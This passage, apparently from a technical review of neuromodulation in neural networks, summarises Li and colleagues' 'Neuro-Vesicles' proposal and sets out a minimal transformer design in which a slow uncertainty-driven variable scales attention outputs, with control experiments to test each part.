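In *Neuro-Vesicles*, Li and colleagues not only criticise existing forms of artificial neuromodulation but also specify a replacement. Their modulators are discrete objects, named after the packets that hold transmitter in a neuron. A vesicle has a content vector, a type, a location in the network, a remaining lifetime and an internal state. It goes through five stages:

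1. Emission: each part of the network creates vesicles at random, at a rate that depends on its activations and gradients.
2. Migration: a vesicle moves along the network's connections, with a preference for places where the gradient or the uncertainty is large.
3. Docking: at each location, it attaches with a probability that depends on the local activity and its own content.
4. Release: an attached vesicle can change activations, weights, the local learning rule or an external memory.
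5. Decay: its lifetime runs down, and the program deletes it.

For large numbers of vesicles, Li and colleagues replace the individual objects with a density ρ at each location:

ρ(t+1) = ρ(t) + emission − δρ(t) + net migration

Without migration, this is the equation for a fading signal with time constant 1/δ. A decay rate δ of 0.02 gives the time constant of 50 steps used in earlier examples.

Li and colleagues set out a six-step procedure for a prototype but report no experiments, so all five criteria are untested. They describe the paper as "theory-heavy and experiment-light". The release stage may not count as modulation, because a vesicle can add a vector to the activations and so supply content. Migration may also need to change for a transformer, because vesicles move only in the direction of information flow and would collect in the last layers unless the designer added a way back.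 Li and colleagues expect the mechanism to need extra memory and computation and to make it hard to work out which rule caused an effect. They also say it could become unstable if too many vesicles build up.

### A minimal design for a transformer

One stored number, m, could meet all the criteria if the model computed it from its own activations and used it in every layer. The criteria don't require moving particles. The proposed design below combines parts from existing systems.

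The number needs an input, x, such as a probe's estimate of the model's uncertainty minus its usual level. The program updates m by

m ← (1 − 1/τ)m + x/τ

so that m follows a running average of x. Ideally it would do this after every token, but that would make training very slow. A transformer normally processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel. If every layer needed the latest m, each token would have to wait for the one before, and a 1,000-token text would take 1,000 steps in sequence. Updating m once every 50 tokens reduces this to 20. *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) uses a similar compromise on a chip with electronic neurons, where a small network reads their average activity and adjusts three gains every 40 milliseconds.

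Each layer then has to read m as a gain. A convenient place is the output of attention, just before the matrix that converts it into an addition to the residual stream. Entry i of that output is multiplied by

g(i) = exp(k(i) × m)

where k(i) is a learned sensitivity that plays the part of a receptor. If k(i) is 0.2, the gain is 1.22 when m is 1 and 0.82 when m is −1. A negative k(i) reverses these effects. The exponential keeps every gain above zero, so m can never reverse the sign of an input. The chip uses the same form and keeps each gain within a factor of 1.3 of its normal value.

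If every sensitivity k(i) starts at 0, every gain starts at 1, and an existing model behaves as before until training changes the sensitivities. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) also starts the gains of its small networks at 1. The design would add 4,096 sensitivities to each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, or 131,072 in total, which is less than 0.002% of the model's number of weights.

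Where the gain is applied matters, because normalisation would cancel a single factor applied to the whole residual stream. *GAIN* (2026) points out that scaling the entries of the attention output gives exactly the same result as scaling the matrix that follows. A change in m would therefore act like a temporary change to connections in every layer, although the stored weights would not change.

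Some evidence suggests that a global signal can be useful in a transformer. *NeuMoSync* (2026) added a learned controller to a transformer that classifies images. Over a series of tasks with random labels, the ordinary model's ability to learn fell sharply, while all three versions with the controller kept theirs, with modest overhead. *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (2026) describes a recurrent transformer whose modules send their state to a shared field and receive modulation from it. Its subtitle, "Certifiability, not Superiority", indicates that better performance is not its main claim.

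To modulate plasticity, the training program could multiply every weight change by exp(c × m), where c sets how strongly m affects learning. This would count as neuromodulation only during training, unless the model also had weights that change during use. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) describes a model with such weights, called "fast weights", which are added to the feedforward layers and change within a single text. One version updates them with a neuromodulated rule based on joint activity, which worked best when feedback was sparse. Another uses gradients and worked best when feedback was plentiful. A service with many users would have to store separate fast weights for each conversation.

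The gain would also affect learning even if c is 0. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity that the weight multiplies, so a gain of 1.22 makes the weight change 22% larger, other things being equal. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) keeps its gain near the output of the network for a related reason. Gain in every layer during learning could alter the network's learned features as well as its sensitivity to them.

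Each part of the design therefore needs its own intervention:

| Part | Intervention | Result if the part works |
|---|---|---|
| Slow variable | Make the model uncertain about several unrelated subjects, then give it the same neutral text each time | m rises for every subject and fades with time constant τ |
| Link to the model's state | Replace m with a recording of m from another conversation | Any benefit from m disappears |
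| Gain in every layer | Hold m at several levels while the model reads the same text | Updates change in most layers, by more than after a word swap, and the topic stays the same |
| Scaling of weight changes | Fix all gains at 1 and repeat one training step with different values of m | Weight changes keep their direction but differ in size |

The recording is a useful control because its levels and fluctuations are realistic but unrelated to what the model is doing. If the model performs just as well with the recording, the state-dependence is real but serves no purpose. The topic check is also essential, because training could give high sensitivities to entries that carry a particular subject. Raising m would then make the model talk about that subject, and the design would fail on modulation even though it uses only multiplication.

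The key-value cache can preserve the effects of the slow variable m after m has returned to 0. To measure how much of the persistence comes from m itself, a researcher should recompute the cache with m at 0, restore m to its high level, and compare the result with a run that keeps the old cache but sets m to 0.
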